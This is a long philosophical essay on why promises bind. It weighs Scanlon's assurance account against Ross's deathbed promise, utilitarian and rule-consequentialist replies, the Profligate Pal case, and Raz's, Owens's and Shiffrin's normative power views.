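Without the announcement, the equation becomes *c* = 0.4*c*, and its only solution is 0. So Kolodny and Wallace are right that Principle F can't create an expectation from nothing, though it can build on a weak one, as Van Roojen says. Their real disagreement is about where the initial 0.5 comes from. The strangers at the river can get it from truthfulness but not from a practice.

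In his reply, van Roojen suggests that the driver's reason may be weaker when her friend is less confident. But if two drivers make the same promise and one has a reputation for forgetting, it would be strange if she owed her passenger less because of that reputation. Scanlon's own case of the Profligate Pal, discussed later, raises this difficulty in an extreme form.

Roth defends Scanlon by looking at what the promisee does. A guest who overhears the driver's promise may come to believe that she will keep it, but he hasn't accepted it and can't release her. So accepting a promise must be more than believing it. Roth proposes that when the friend accepts, he forms an intention *that the driver take him home*, and lets her know. Roth combines this with cognitivism, a view some philosophers hold, on which anyone who intends something to happen believes that it will. The friend's expectation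 then comes with his acceptance, so he doesn't have to infer it from an obligation that doesn't exist yet, and Scanlon's account avoids the circularity.

This depends heavily on cognitivism, which is controversial. People often seem to intend things they are far from sure they will manage, such as giving up smoking. Berta's case is also awkward for Roth, because she seems to accept Albert's promise while doubting he will keep it. Roth also says that the promisee *settles* whether the promisor will act, because there is no obligation until the promisee accepts. If that is right, the friend's decision seems to matter at least as much as his expectation, and Roth's account comes closer to Hart's idea that a promisee gains authority over the promisor's will.

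Encarnacion (2014), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against Kolodny and Wallace but then revises the theory. He objects that it wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises, because they can't give anyone the required assurance. On his revised view, the obligation comes from the *attempt* to give assurance, whereas Scanlon required the attempt to succeed. This removes the circle, since the obligation no longer depends on the friend expecting anything. It also means that the friend's state of mind is no longer what obliges the promisor.

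### Predictions that assure and do not bind

Even if the circle is harmless, Principle F may bind people who never promised anything. Owens argues that if promises existed to give people reliable information about the future, predictions should bind as promises do.

Owens imagines that you and he are both invited to a party, which you will enjoy only if he stays away. When you ask him for an assurance, he says that he would love to go, but that his doctor has just given him a vaccine and says its side effects will keep him in bed for 48 hours. This gives you better grounds for confidence than if he had only said that he meant to stay at home, since medical facts are less likely to change than intentions. Yet if the doctor is wrong and Owens feels well, he is free to go, and at most he ought to warn you. If he had assured you by expressing an intention to stay away, he might have been obliged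 to do so.

A defender of Scanlon might reply that Owens's illness wasn't under his control, whereas promises concern things that are. But people also predict their own choices. In another of Owens's examples, someone says on Friday that joining Saturday's demonstration is entirely up to him, but that he will very probably decide to go and the organisers may reasonably keep him a seat on the coach. If Saturday's newspaper changes his mind about the cause, he owes the organisers a warning but doesn't have to march. They wanted correct information as much as they would have if he had promised, and making his prediction true would have been no more of a burden to him than carrying out a decision. Owens concludes that the interest in information can't explain why only some of these statements bind.

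Scanlon does not think that predictions bind. He says that someone who merely asserts something has at most a duty to protect others from loss, and can meet it with a timely warning. Owens therefore reads Principle F as applying only to expressions of intention. That reading gives the right answers, but Scanlon must still explain why the principle should exclude predictions even though the hearer has the same need for assurance in both cases.

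Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, attacks Principle F more directly, with a case where the speaker does express an intention. Jacob is finishing school while his country is at war, and his father is losing sleep for fear that he will enlist. Jacob could promise not to. Instead he explains why the idea repels him. He objects to the way his country is fighting, he has bad shins, and he plans to go to university with the love of his life, where they will campaign for pacifism. His father is reassured, as they both wanted. Then the relationship ends, Jacob discovers boots that protect his shins, the enemy kills a close friend of his, and he decides to enlist. He is relieved that he never promised. Lewinsohn thinks Jacob has reason to be relieved, since he doesn't owe it to his father to stay out of the army in the way he would if he had promised. Yet Jacob seems to have met every condition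 of Principle F.

Scanlon's defenders could say that Jacob led his father to expect only that he wouldn't enlist *unless his reasons changed*. Lewinsohn replies that a promise, too, justifies an expectation only on the assumption that the promisor will keep it. By the same reasoning, someone who promises not to enlist would lead his father to expect only that he won't enlist unless he breaks his promise, and nobody could violate an obligation to meet that expectation.

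Jacob probably ought to tell his father before he goes, and Principles D and L can explain why. It is much harder to believe that he needs his father's permission. Someone who believes this can cite Scanlon's remark that Jacob could easily have said he might change his mind. But Owens doubts it is fair to impose so heavy a duty on someone merely for forgetting to add a disclaimer. He discusses a man who sells a house and mentions that he means to build a home for himself on the vacant plot next door. Years later the man sells the plot, and the new owner puts up a petrol station. If the man was sincere and never undertook to build, he need not have wronged the buyer of the house.

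Owens also questions whether promises work by strengthening expectations. The driver may hate being bound. She would then be quite likely to take her friend home if he accepts her statement that she intends to, but less likely if he insists on a promise. If they both know this about her and he insists anyway, her promise lowers his confidence but still binds her.

Friedrich and Southwood can handle several of these cases. They describe a regular at a bar, Gazza, who sincerely tells the barman that he wouldn't take a job in another town. The barman is pleased and believes him. If Gazza later takes the job, he breaks no obligation, because he was only sharing his plans and did not invite the barman to trust him to stay. They could say the same about Jacob, who asked his father to consider his reasons and not to put faith in his character. But they then have to explain what an invitation to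 trust adds to a sincere statement of intention. They answer that the speaker *licenses* the hearer to have faith in her and, in a sense, to hold her to certain standards. This comes close to saying that she gives him a claim on her, which is how the past-act account describes a promise.

Another response is to accept that promises aren't special. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Elinor Mason argues that a promise is just one way of inducing someone to trust you, and that breaking it wrongs them in exactly the way misleading them with a lie would. This makes the theory simpler, but it fits the spearman who lied about returning the boomerang better than the one who meant to return it.

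### Does the account look forward?

An expectation account can base an obligation on a past event, even though expectations concern the future. Principle F applies to the driver because she *led* her friend to expect a lift, which is already a past fact when she is deciding whether to take him. In the matched situations described at the start, where he expects the lift equally whether or not she ever promised it, Principle F obliges her only if she really gave him the expectation. Thomson's invitation to rely, Friedrich and Southwood's invitation to trust, and the attempt to assure on which Encarnacion's version rests are also past events.

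Scanlon justifies the principle by appealing to the value of being able to get assurance, much as Rawls justified having a practice by appealing to its benefits. But the driver's duty on a particular night still depends on what she did.

A purely forward-looking version would have to value satisfied expectations whatever their source. Bentham and other utilitarians counted disappointment as a kind of pain, and economists explain some laboratory results with guilt-aversion models, which assume that people dislike falling short of what others expect of them. On this view, the driver has just as much reason to take her friend home if he wrongly believes she promised to. By staying, she would also disappoint a guest who overheard her promise and is looking forward to having the sofa to himself once they have gone. His disappointment counts in the same way as the friend's, even though he could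 not demand that she leave or release her from her promise.

She could also satisfy this version by changing what her friend expects. Suppose he has had a lot to drink and has forgotten about the lift by midnight. If she slips away, she disappoints no expectation, so on this version her only reason to take him is whatever good the lift would do him, just as if she had never promised. Principle F still requires her to take him, because he never agreed to go without the lift.

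## A promise to a dying person that no one else heard

Death removes a promisee's expectations even more completely than forgetting does. Ross (1939), in *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, imagines a dying man, A, who entrusts his property to B because B promises to give it to C. C knows nothing of A's wishes or of the promise. After A dies, B realises that D would make better use of the property. B doesn't believe the dead know what happens to the living. Ross thinks honest people would still regard giving the property to D as "an outrageous breach of trust".

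Before Ross, Sidgwick reported in *Methods of Ethics* (1874) that people ordinarily think promises to the dead binding, although nothing can injure the dead, and that some think them even more sacred than promises to the living. In the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers set the case on a desert island. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), Smart supposes that he has promised a friend dying there to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. Nobody else knows about the promise, and after his rescue he decides that a hospital could do more good with the money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics used the case against act utilitarians, the act consequentialists who judge outcomes by people's happiness or well-being.

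### The harms that are missing

Ross was replying to W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, a utilitarian who had listed the harms a broken promise does. The promisee loses the promised benefit and feels disappointed. The promisor loses some of his reputation, and with it some of his ability to do good alongside others. Society loses some of its confidence in promises.

The consequences of breaking the promise give B little reason to prefer C. D would gain more from the property than C would lose by going without it. A can no longer feel disappointed, and C never expected anything. B's reputation is safe as long as he keeps quiet, and nobody will trust promises less because of a breach they never hear about.

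A did rely on B, and might otherwise have made a will or found someone more trustworthy. But on a forward-looking theory, only harm still to come matters, and A will never feel the harm of having trusted the wrong man. B also can't take back the comfort that the promise gave A, because A enjoyed it while he was alive.

The remaining possible harm is to B's own character. Ross grants that by breaking this promise, B may weaken his respect for promises and go on to break others that even a utilitarian would want him to keep. He answers that, for Pickard-Cambridge, keeping promises is always subordinate to doing the most good, so B would harm his character more by passing up the greater good. This doesn't settle the matter, because an act can be right and still weaken a useful habit. Smart, a utilitarian, counts the damage to the habit as a real harm.

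### What expectations explain

The case challenges the theory that promises bind because of the expectations they raise, which explains most promises quite well. Suppose a man announces that he intends to give up alcohol for a year, then has a drink after a week. Sidgwick says that people will at worst ridicule him as inconsistent, but that if he had pledged to abstain, they would blame him as untrustworthy. He concludes that the duty is to meet expectations we have intentionally raised in others. In a later chapter of *Methods of Ethics*, he gives the utilitarian explanation that every disappointed expectation is an evil, and a greater one the more secure the person felt. If the expectation was normal and reasonable, the breach also shakes the confidence of everyone else who learns of it. Jan Narveson added that promisees benefit before the promisor does anything, because they can look forward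 to the act and plan around it.

Liberman reports that Atiyah, who was not an act utilitarian, listed what act utilitarianism can explain about promises. On this theory, a promise has to be communicated and accepted because otherwise it raises no expectation. A promisor may break a promise to avoid a disaster, because the disaster is worse than the disappointment. Promises obtained by fraud or threats don't bind, because promising would be less useful if they did.

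The theory also explains why some promises bind more strongly than others. Pickard-Cambridge pointed out that everyone takes a promise to attend a dinner party more seriously than a promise to attend an "At Home", a less formal reception where one guest more or less hardly matters. He argued that both promises should bind equally if having promised were itself the reason to keep them.

Ross replies that nothing in his view requires this. He treats the strength of a promise as something like a product of two factors. One is how much the promisee values the promised service, and the other depends on how the promisor made the promise, so an explicit and repeated promise binds more than a casual one. A promised benefit counts *n* times as much as the same benefit unpromised, where *n* is always greater than 1. If the promised benefit is worth *v* and the best alternative is worth *w*, the promisor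 should keep the promise unless *w* is greater than *nv*.

Ross compares a promise to visit a sick friend who longs for company with a promise to join a theatre party that would hardly miss him. He gives no value for *n*, but suppose it is 5, the visit is worth 20, and his presence at the theatre is worth 2. If he could instead give accident victims help worth 50, he should miss the theatre, since 5 × 2 is only 10, but still visit his friend, since 5 × 20 is 100. Both Ross and the utilitarians can therefore explain why promises vary in strength.

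The same formula shows how strong Ross's claim about the deathbed promise is. If the property is worth 100 to C, and *n* is again 5, B should keep his promise when the property would be worth 120 to D, but not when it would be worth 600. Ross says he is probably no stricter about promises than a utilitarian is, but he disagrees with utilitarians about why promises bind.

### Giving the money to the hospital

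Smart accepts that he ought to give his friend's fortune to the hospital, though he admits he would probably keep the promise out of habit. He also thinks that if he broke it and others found out, perhaps from a note washed ashore in a bottle, it would be rational for them to condemn him, because blaming people who break promises generally does good, even when a particular breach was right. On his view, our readiness to blame B doesn't show that B did wrong.

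Singer's position leads to the same verdict. He wants people to habitually keep their promises, except where doing so is clearly worse even counting the value of the practice and of the expectations they raised. In the deathbed case, no expectations remain and a secret breach doesn't damage the practice, so a fairly small gain to D should be enough to justify breaking the promise.

Smart thinks that ordinary moral opinion is partly superstitious. One might say this of our views about promises to the dead, since perhaps people dimly imagine that A will be pleased or hurt. Ross considered this suggestion and replied that we think the same way about a living promisee who is too far away ever to learn what we did. That is a good answer to the suggestion, but it doesn't answer Smart's broader complaint that people revere rules for their own sake.

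In the airline case described earlier, Alyssa promises a stranger, Brendan, that she will post a bad review, and he will never know whether she does. Smart would presumably say that she needn't post it, and few people would find this shocking. Narveson claims, more generally, that most people wouldn't keep a promise once it was clear that the promisee no longer cared. This is probably true, but Ross agrees that such a promise no longer binds, because breaking it wouldn't let anyone down. Brendan still cares about the review, but an act consequentialist has to treat the two situations alike unless his wish matters even though he will never know whether Alyssa fulfilled it.

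### Risk and habit

Other consequentialists say that B should almost always keep his promise in real life, because he can never be certain that a breach will stay secret. Atiyah made a similar point about chain reactions, such as when a borrower fails to repay one loan and then has bad credit for years. The chance of such damage may be small, but the damage could be so great that people should risk it only for a clear gain.

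Suppose the hospital would do 100 units more good than the jockey club, and the scandal would do 2,000 units of harm if the truth came out. If the probability of discovery is *p*, the expected harm is 2,000*p*, which is more than 100 only if *p* is above 1 in 20. A note in a bottle is much less likely than that. Breaking the promise would also damage Smart's habits and put him under the strain of lying, since he expects to have to say "the hospital" whenever someone asks what his friend wanted. But however large these harms are, we can imagine a hospital that does enough good to outweigh them, as Ross did with his units of good.

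B's possible bias is a better reason for caution. Ross mentions that B might decide he could make the best use of the property himself. A man who reaches that conclusion should doubt his reasoning, and may do better on the whole by keeping his promise. This is much less of a worry for Smart, who gains nothing when the hospital benefits.

These considerations cannot explain any duty Alyssa may have to write the review, even a weak one, because Liberman's story rules out both the risk of discovery and damage to her habits.

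### Explaining the intuition away

Norcross accepts that the intuition exists but denies that it tells us which act is right. In his example, which Liberman describes, John promises his dying grandfather to return a statue to the temple the old man stole it from. The temple is long abandoned, and the statue is worth little. On his way there, John meets a merchant who offers him a moderate sum for the statue, and we are to assume that selling it would do the most good.

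Norcross suggests that someone with a proper commitment to keeping promises would find it hard to sell the statue, even though selling it would be right. We may admire the commitment and mistake our admiration for a judgement about the act. His argument about the lifetime benefits of a firm habit of keeping promises applies to John too. Liberman points out that keeping the promise is still wrong on Norcross's theory, which is what the critic disputes. She also doubts that the explanation works for every case. Norcross prefers *scalar* consequentialism, which ranks acts as better or worse without requiring the best one. On that view, John does less good by returning the statue than he could, but he violates no requirement.

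The statue case is not an ideal test because the statue was stolen, and some people may think that John should return it to the temple whether or not he promised.

Alyssa's case avoids this problem. It also leaves Norcross less to appeal to, since she has no admirable habit of keeping her word that we could confuse with a duty. He could reply that this is why the intuition about her is so faint. But Ross's formula also predicts a faint intuition, because her promise was casual and the review mattered little. Under the formula, she has no duty at all if *v* stands for the good that the review would do, which is nothing. She has a duty only if *v* stands for how much Brendan wanted the review, and Ross's phrase about value in the promisee's eyes suggests this reading.

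Páll Árdal, another defender of an expectation account, thought deathbed promises too unusual to teach us much about promising. He added a utilitarian reason to keep them, which is that people die more happily if they know that others generally keep such promises. Liberman objects that this won't cover all cases, and Atiyah had noted that secret promises remain a problem. If nobody learns that B broke his word, other dying people will be no less comforted. The case is still relevant despite being unusual, because Ross chose it to separate influences that normally occur together. Alyssa's promise is also an ordinary one, except that very little depends on it.

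### Whether A can still lose something

A consequentialist might also say that the dead have interests. If A's life goes better when his property reaches C, then B harms A by giving it to D, even though A will never know. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can harm the dead. But if B can, his reason to honour A's wish is forward-looking again, because his choice still affects A.

However, this reason would exist without the promise. A wanted C to have the property before B said anything, and he would have had the same interest if B had merely listened. A consequentialist could add that A also had an interest in B keeping his word, but would then need to explain why people have that interest apart from what keeping it achieves. Even if A's interest counts, D's gain can still outweigh it.

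The same is true of Brendan, who is alive and wants the review to exist. On some theories of well-being, people benefit when they get what they want, whether or not they know it. Alyssa would then have some reason to write the review, but she would have had the same reason if Brendan had told her his wish and she had promised nothing.

The past-act account has its own difficulty with the dead. Owens says that a promise gives the promisee authority over what the promisor does. James S. Taylor objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that a dead man can't use any authority. Sidgwick had noticed a similar problem with release. If only the promisee can cancel a promise, B can never be released from a promise to A once A is dead, however absurd it becomes. Ross solves this by asking what A would want if he were alive and knew the circumstances. If B is convinced that A would no longer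 want C to have the property, the duty ends. Ross says a utilitarian can't use this test because she may consider only what is likely to happen, not what would have happened if A had lived.

### Whether B should have promised

The expectation theory also bears on whether we should make promises. In *A plethora of promises*, Michael Cholbi argues that if the assurance promises give does enough good to oblige us to keep them, it will often oblige us to make them. Matilda and Ned are perfect for each other but wary after earlier relationships, and both would feel more secure if they married. On the utilitarian view, each apparently has a duty to make the promises that marrying involves. Cecilia, the best candidate for mayor of her town, ought to run, but it would be even better if she *promised* to run, since this would reassure her supporters and strengthen her resolve. Most of us think people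 are free to decide whether to make promises like these.

Liberman replies that people often want others to choose freely. A host may prefer a guest's silence about the food to polite praise, and Ned may prefer not to marry Matilda if she proposes because she thinks morality requires it. If she already wants to marry him, a duty to propose adds nothing to her motivation, and if she doesn't, proposing may not do the most good. But Liberman grants that some duties to promise remain, because some promisees don't care about the promisor's reasons.

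Cholbi also says that, for utilitarians, if it would be wrong to break a promise, it would nearly always have been wrong not to make it. That seems too strong. If the driver had never promised her friend a lift, he might easily have found another ride. Breaking the promise leaves him stranded, so it can be wrong for her to break it even though she had no need to make it.

The deathbed case is a stranger version of Cholbi's result. A promise would comfort A in his last hours, and B would lose nothing by making it if he is free to ignore it later. An act consequentialist should therefore tell B to promise A that C will get the property, and then give it to D. Liberman's reply does not help much here, since A needs only to believe that B is willing.

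### Rules for everyone

If every dying person knew that people reasoned this way, deathbed promises would give them little comfort. Act consequentialists can't use this as a reason for B to keep his promise, because breaking it secretly won't affect what others know. Rule consequentialists can use it, because they begin by asking what would happen if people in general accepted a rule.

In Brad Hooker's version, which Liberman sets out, an act is wrong if it violates the code of rules that would be expected to produce the most well-being, with some priority for the worst off, if nearly everyone in each new generation internalised it. Internalising a rule means accepting it and feeling moved to follow it, as well as knowing it. Hooker argues that the best code would not include an exception for promises that would do no good to keep. Promises are often inconvenient to keep, so with such an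 exception promisors would convince themselves that theirs were useless, and promisees would lose the assurance they wanted. Under a rule without the exception, B must give the property to C, and Alyssa must write the review.

Smart calls this kind of reasoning "superstitious rule-worship". He adapts Mill's comparison of moral rules to the nautical almanac, the tables sailors use to work out their position. Suppose the tables gave the right position only 99% of the time, while a long direct calculation always gave it. A sailor in a hurry should use the tables. But if he has done the calculation and is sure of it, he would be foolish to steer by the tables when they disagree. Likewise, Smart sees no reason for B to follow a rule that is better in most cases if B knows that giving the property to D is better in this case.

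A rule consequentialist could add an exception for cases where breaking the promise does more good. With enough such exceptions, however, the code would require the same acts as act consequentialism, and the theory would collapse into it. Hooker can avoid this because people have to learn the rules, and each exception makes the code harder to teach and remember. At some point this difficulty outweighs the benefit of adding another exception. Liberman accepts this answer, and it seems to prevent the collapse. But it doesn't answer Smart, who wants to know why B should obey the rule when B is sure that doing so gives the worse result. A rule consequentialist who cares about rules only because they do good has no obvious reply. One who also thinks it unfair to make an exception of oneself can give that as a reason, but then the theory no longer rests on consequences alone.

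Liberman raises a different objection to Hooker's rule, which is strict because promisors are biased. Biased promisors will also be too quick to decide that someone deceived them or that a more important duty conflicts with the promise. By the same reasoning, the best code should remove those excuses too, and nobody wants that. She suggests on Hooker's behalf that a permissive rule might work if other people blamed promisors who misjudged their excuses. Such blame could restrain someone who promised in public, but not B, because nobody else heard his promise.

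### How closely the futures match

Ross's case should be easier to match than the driver's, because only B remembers the promise. A fair comparison needs two situations in which A has the same wishes. In the first, A asks B to give the property to C, and B promises. In the second, A makes the same request, B says he will do whatever seems best, and A entrusts him with the property anyway. A then dies, and B's choice between C and D would have the same effects on everyone else in either situation. If B owes C the property only in the first situation, his duty doesn't depend on those effects.

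B's memories still differ, and he might feel guiltier about giving the property to D after promising. But the guilt would be a small harm compared with D's gain, and B would feel it because he already believed he had done wrong.

Even so, the comparison doesn't establish the past-act account. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats deathbed promises as a problem for all expectation theories, because the dead expect nothing. That objection works against theories that count only expectations someone still has. But Scanlon's Principle F still requires B to give the property to C, because A never agreed to release B from the promise. In the same way, it requires the driver to give the lift her friend has forgotten.

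Ross also describes the reverse case, an expectation without a promise. A foreigner who claims to speak perfect English misunderstands an idiom and thinks Ross has promised him something. If Ross did not do it, the man would be just as disappointed as a real promisee. Ross says he might well help the man out of kindness, but would not feel bound as he would by a promise. Sidgwick partly disagrees. He thinks a speaker must sometimes satisfy the expectation created by a natural misunderstanding of a promise, though as a matter of justice and not of good faith.

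It is unclear how much weight these reactions deserve. Norcross says it is hard to describe in detail a case where breaking a promise is obviously better and also obviously wrong. Readers may also not believe what the story tells them, and may still suspect that someone will find out or that B is really after the property. Liberman concludes that such cases count against consequentialism but are not enough to refute it. Ross says he doesn't need artificial cases to convince him that promises bind, and uses them only to isolate the point for theorists who deny it.

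People react strongly to the deathbed case, but they may not be reacting to the promise alone. A handed over his property because B promised, so if B breaks the promise, he keeps control of property he got on a condition he then ignored. That seems wrong in much the same way as taking money for goods and not delivering them. Brendan gave Alyssa nothing, so her case is the better test of whether a bare promise binds, and most people react to it much less strongly. Anyone who is sure about B but feels nothing about Alyssa may be responding mainly to the fact that A handed over his property.

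## A loan promise that the lender does not believe

In another of Scanlon's cases, a lender also parts with his property because of a promise, but he doesn't expect the borrower to keep it. The borrower, whom Scanlon calls the Profligate Pal, is a friend who has let him down before. He asks for a loan and promises to pay it back. As Owens retells the story, the lender accepts the promise anyway, because treating it as worthless would humiliate his friend.

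Most people would say that the Pal owes the money. But under Scanlon's Principle F, a promise binds only if the promisor has led the promisee to expect performance. The lender doesn't expect repayment, and the Pal, who knows his reputation, has no good reason to think the lender does. So under the principle, his record of broken promises exempts him from repaying, while a more reliable friend who borrowed the same sum with the same words would have to repay.

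### Gratitude for the loan

According to Shiffrin, Scanlon concedes that it is counter-intuitive to deny that the Pal must repay, and suggests that the duty has another source, such as gratitude for the lender's kindness.

Shiffrin finds this unconvincing. If the money was a gift, gratitude hardly requires the Pal to return it, since returning a present usually offends the giver. The lender can also make clear that it isn't a gift. In her version, the lender thinks the promise is sincere but hopelessly unrealistic, and he tells the Pal that this is a deal and that he wants the Pal to shape up and repay him. He doesn't expect to get his money back, but his low opinion of the Pal doesn't seem to reduce what the Pal owes him.

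Release is a further problem for Scanlon's explanation. If the lender later says "forget about the money", the Pal no longer has to repay the loan. The lender can't cancel a debt of gratitude that way, and the Pal now has more to be grateful for. Nor has the lender given up an expectation of repayment, since he never had one.

Shiffrin also objects that kindness or gratitude favours keeping many of the promises that Scanlon does think binding, too. If finding another duty in the Pal's case shows that his promise created no obligation, the same reasoning would show that those promises create none.

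Still, the Pal's case has the same flaw as Ross's deathbed case. The Pal has someone else's money, which he got on the condition that he would return it, and this may be why we think he must repay it. Shiffrin's variation on the Guilty Secret avoids the problem. Harold is now so vain about his secret that he thinks his friend Hedda is almost certain to gossip, and he tells her so. She sincerely promises to keep quiet. He has given her nothing and expects her to betray him, yet she would wrong him by telling. Kindness doesn't explain why it would be wrong, because telling people might be the kindest thing to do if Hedda knew that the secret was harmless and that Harold would calm down once it was out.

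Hedda's case is also a problem for Encarnacion's revision of Scanlon's view, which says that the obligation comes from the attempt to give assurance. Hedda knows that Harold won't be reassured, and it is doubtful whether people can attempt something they know they can't achieve.

Southwood and Friedrich (2009) argue more generally in *Promises beyond assurance* that giving assurance is neither sufficient nor necessary for the kind of obligation a promise creates. Gazza assured the barman but stayed free to take the job elsewhere, so assurance isn't sufficient. Nor is it necessary, since Albert can hardly defend another affair by pointing out that Berta never quite believed his promise.

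On Friedrich and Southwood's own view, the Pal must repay because he invited the lender to trust him and the lender accepted, or at least didn't refuse. They suggest that someone who accepts such an invitation without feeling any trust may be giving the promisor a chance to earn it. That fits Shiffrin's lender better than Scanlon's, who accepts only to spare his friend's feelings. Still, neither lender's disbelief releases the Pal from his obligation, because each lender let the promise stand.

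### Raz's protected reasons

If the lender's beliefs don't create the debt, perhaps the promise creates it directly. Past-act accounts of this kind are usually called normative power theories. A normative power is the ability to change what someone must or may do by communicating the intention to change it. Shiffrin thinks such powers are less mysterious than Hume supposed, because we use one whenever we give consent. A patient's agreement to an examination is enough to make permissible what would otherwise be an assault. To the objection that consent only removes a duty, whereas a promise creates one, Shiffrin replies that consent creates duties too, such as the patient's duty to tell the doctor about a change of mind.

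Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of what the power to promise produces. Faggion (2025) traces how his view developed in *Promises as protected reasons*. In Raz's early work, a promise gives the promisor a reason to do the act and a reason not to act on certain considerations against it. He calls the second an *exclusionary* reason, and the combination a *protected* reason. Suppose the Pal has the money ready and then sees a cheap holiday advertised. On Raz's account, he may not act on the attractions of the holiday at all. If his promise were just one more consideration to weigh, he could go on holiday if he wanted to badly enough.

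The exclusion has limits. In Raz's example, Colin promises his wife that he will base decisions about their son's education only on what is best for the boy. He may have to give up writing a book to keep a job that pays for a better school. But he would still be wrong to kidnap someone and spend the ransom on school fees, because a promise can't exclude considerations of justice.

In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, Owens (2016) shows how exclusion differs from weighing. In his example, he has promised to go on holiday with you, but then suffers an injury and receives an attractive invitation to go elsewhere. The promise excludes the invitation but not the injury. Owens gives no figures, but suppose the promise counts 5 in favour of going with you, the injury 3 against and the invitation 4 against. The injury doesn't outweigh the promise, so he remains bound. Together, the injury and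 the invitation count 7, and Owens says that he would then be justified in breaking the promise but would still wrong you, because he would be acting on something the promise excludes. If the injury alone counted 6, the promise would no longer bind him and he would not wrong you by staying away. A fixed penalty for breaking promises, like the one in the driver's utility function, would make staying away the better option in both cases, but would not show that he wrongs you only in the first.

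Raz's account explains why the Pal can't discharge his debt by warning the lender. If he could free himself by ringing to say that he preferred the holiday, he would be acting on the kind of reason he had agreed to set aside. He must have intended to bind himself, because people exercise the power to promise by communicating that intention. The lender can release the Pal because only the lender can now decide whether repayment is still worth his while, and he is free to give up his right.

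Raz first argued that people have this power because it makes special relationships possible, in which one person's claim is more than an ordinary interest to weigh against others. He later saw that the value of having the power couldn't justify keeping every promise, because people who break promises can still make new ones. By 2014 he held that a promise gives the promisee "normative assurance". She can safely come to care about the promised act, because the promisor isn't free to decide that it no longer matters. The Pal's lender seems to have assurance in one sense. He doubts that the Pal will repay him, but knows that the Pal will have wronged him if he doesn't.

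Faggion argues that Raz's later account no longer needs a normative power. Suppose a man insults a colleague because he wants to owe her an apology. The insult creates that duty, not his intention to have it. Likewise, on Raz's account, the value of the assurance creates the promisor's duty. Faggion also thinks that promises ultimately protect confidence that the promised act will happen. This brings Raz close to Scanlon, and so back to the difficulty about the Pal, whose lender has no such confidence. One answer is that the lender may come to think better of his friend and could then rely on the promise. But the lender seems to have a right to the money already, even if his opinion never changes.

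### Owens and the right to decide

Owens starts from people's interest in authority. They want certain decisions to be theirs, apart from any interest in what happens. A smoker who expects never to give up may still insist that nobody else has the right to decide whether he smokes. Owens thinks people often want this kind of right over someone else's actions. If the driver promises her friend a lift, he can decide whether she has to take him. He may insist on the lift even if he is unfit and a long walk would do him good. If she had only said she intended to take him, the benefit of the walk might have been a good reason for her to change her mind.

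This fits the Pal's case well. The lender can want the right to demand his money and to decide whether the debt stands, without expecting to be repaid. Owens even leaves open whether promising could survive among people who seldom kept their promises. They might still regret breaking a promise and apologise, and a promisee might value that as respect for her right to decide.

The interest in authority also explains why the promisor owes the act itself. If she could give a warning or pay compensation instead, she would keep the decision the promisee wanted. He must also be able to release her, since he would hardly control the matter if he had to insist on performance. Owens distinguishes release from refusing a promise, which would mean never getting the decision. A promisee who accepts and then releases the promisor may be grateful that she trusted him with it.

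The promisor must intend to be bound because she is giving away part of her authority over her own life, and she can do this only by exercising that authority. Other duties don't require this intention. If a man carelessly breaks a neighbour's window, the neighbour can demand that he pay for it, though neither of them chose this. Owens contrasts this with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A groom thinks he is at a wedding rehearsal, with an old girlfriend standing in for his bride, but the ceremony is real. He has behaved as if he meant to bind himself to the old girlfriend, but Owens thinks no promise prevents him from marrying the woman he loves the next day.

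*The Mental States First Theory of Promising* argues that people often promise without intending to bind themselves. Someone who borrows his brother's baseball glove may promise to look after it only to reassure his brother, foreseeing the obligation but not intending it. This is not a clear counterexample to Owens, because he reassures his brother by binding himself, and people normally intend the means they choose. A harder case for Owens is a person who believes that nobody ever has obligations but who might still promise sincerely. The paper proposes instead that a promise binds because it expresses a resolution to act, on condition that the promisee accepts. The Pal expresses a resolution to repay whether or not anyone believes him. This account is also backward-looking, but it must explain why the Pal owes it to the lender to carry out his resolution, when people don't usually owe it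 to anyone else to carry out theirs.

Friedrich and Southwood object to Owens that someone can grant authority without making a promise. Henry can't find a wife, so he gives a matchmaker, Indira, absolute authority to choose one for him. If he ignores her choice he may be foolish, but they think he doesn't wrong her. They are probably right, but only because Henry asked for her judgement for his own benefit and seems free to take that authority back. If he had also given up the right to take it back, it is hard to see how this would differ from promising to marry whomever she chose.

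Owens's account faces another difficulty when someone asks for a promise to restrain himself. Suppose a smoker makes the only tobacconist in town promise never to sell him cigarettes, even if he later begs her to. On Owens's view, the promise gives the smoker authority over what she may sell him, but it is unclear whether she respects that authority by following his original request or his later one. Owens admits this, and thinks most people would be just as unsure whether she wronged him by giving in. That uncertainty would be odd if a promise were simply a restriction that the promisor places on herself, so it gives his view some support.

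### Shiffrin's two friends

The two people in Shiffrin's main example care about each other, unlike Hume's farmers. Call them Ann and Ben. Ann very much wants to move to a particular city, but only if Ben moves there too. Ben is inclined to go, but he has other attractive options and will soon learn more about them. Both are honest, and each knows it. Suppose neither has the power to promise.

Ben can say that he intends to move, but Ann knows that he is free to change his mind. If she starts preparing, she risks more than he does. She may protect herself by giving up the plan, offer him favours to make the move more attractive, or keep arguing for it until he is sick of the subject. If this goes on, it can damage a friendship between equals, even if neither of them behaves badly. If Ben can promise to move, he can give Ann his right to decide on the merits whether to go. Shiffrin calls promises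 "conversation-stoppers" because Ann no longer needs to persuade him, even if he is still unconvinced.

If Ben only declared a firm intention, Ann would have no say in his decision. Once he promises, the decision is hers, so he can't free himself by warning her that he has changed his mind, but she can release him by giving the decision back. Ben must intend to give it to her because, for Shiffrin, the power to promise is part of a person's right to run his own life, which includes sharing control of it with other people.

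Shiffrin argues that people can have decent close relationships without relying on a social convention, and that such relationships require the power to promise, so people must have that power. Murphy's objection that a power can be desirable without our having it is less effective here, because Shiffrin claims that the power is necessary for treating each other decently, not just useful.

Whether the power is necessary is less certain. Perhaps Ann and Ben could manage with a duty to protect each other from losses caused by relying on what the other said. Shiffrin replies that this duty seems to depend on a power like promising. A speaker can avoid the duty by adding "but don't count on it", and it is puzzling that people can prevent a duty by declaration if they can't create one that way. But the words may work more like a warning sign next to a hole, which prevents a duty by changing what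 it is reasonable for others to do. This comparison doesn't help the defender of reliance with the case of Harold, who does nothing in reliance on Hedda's promise.

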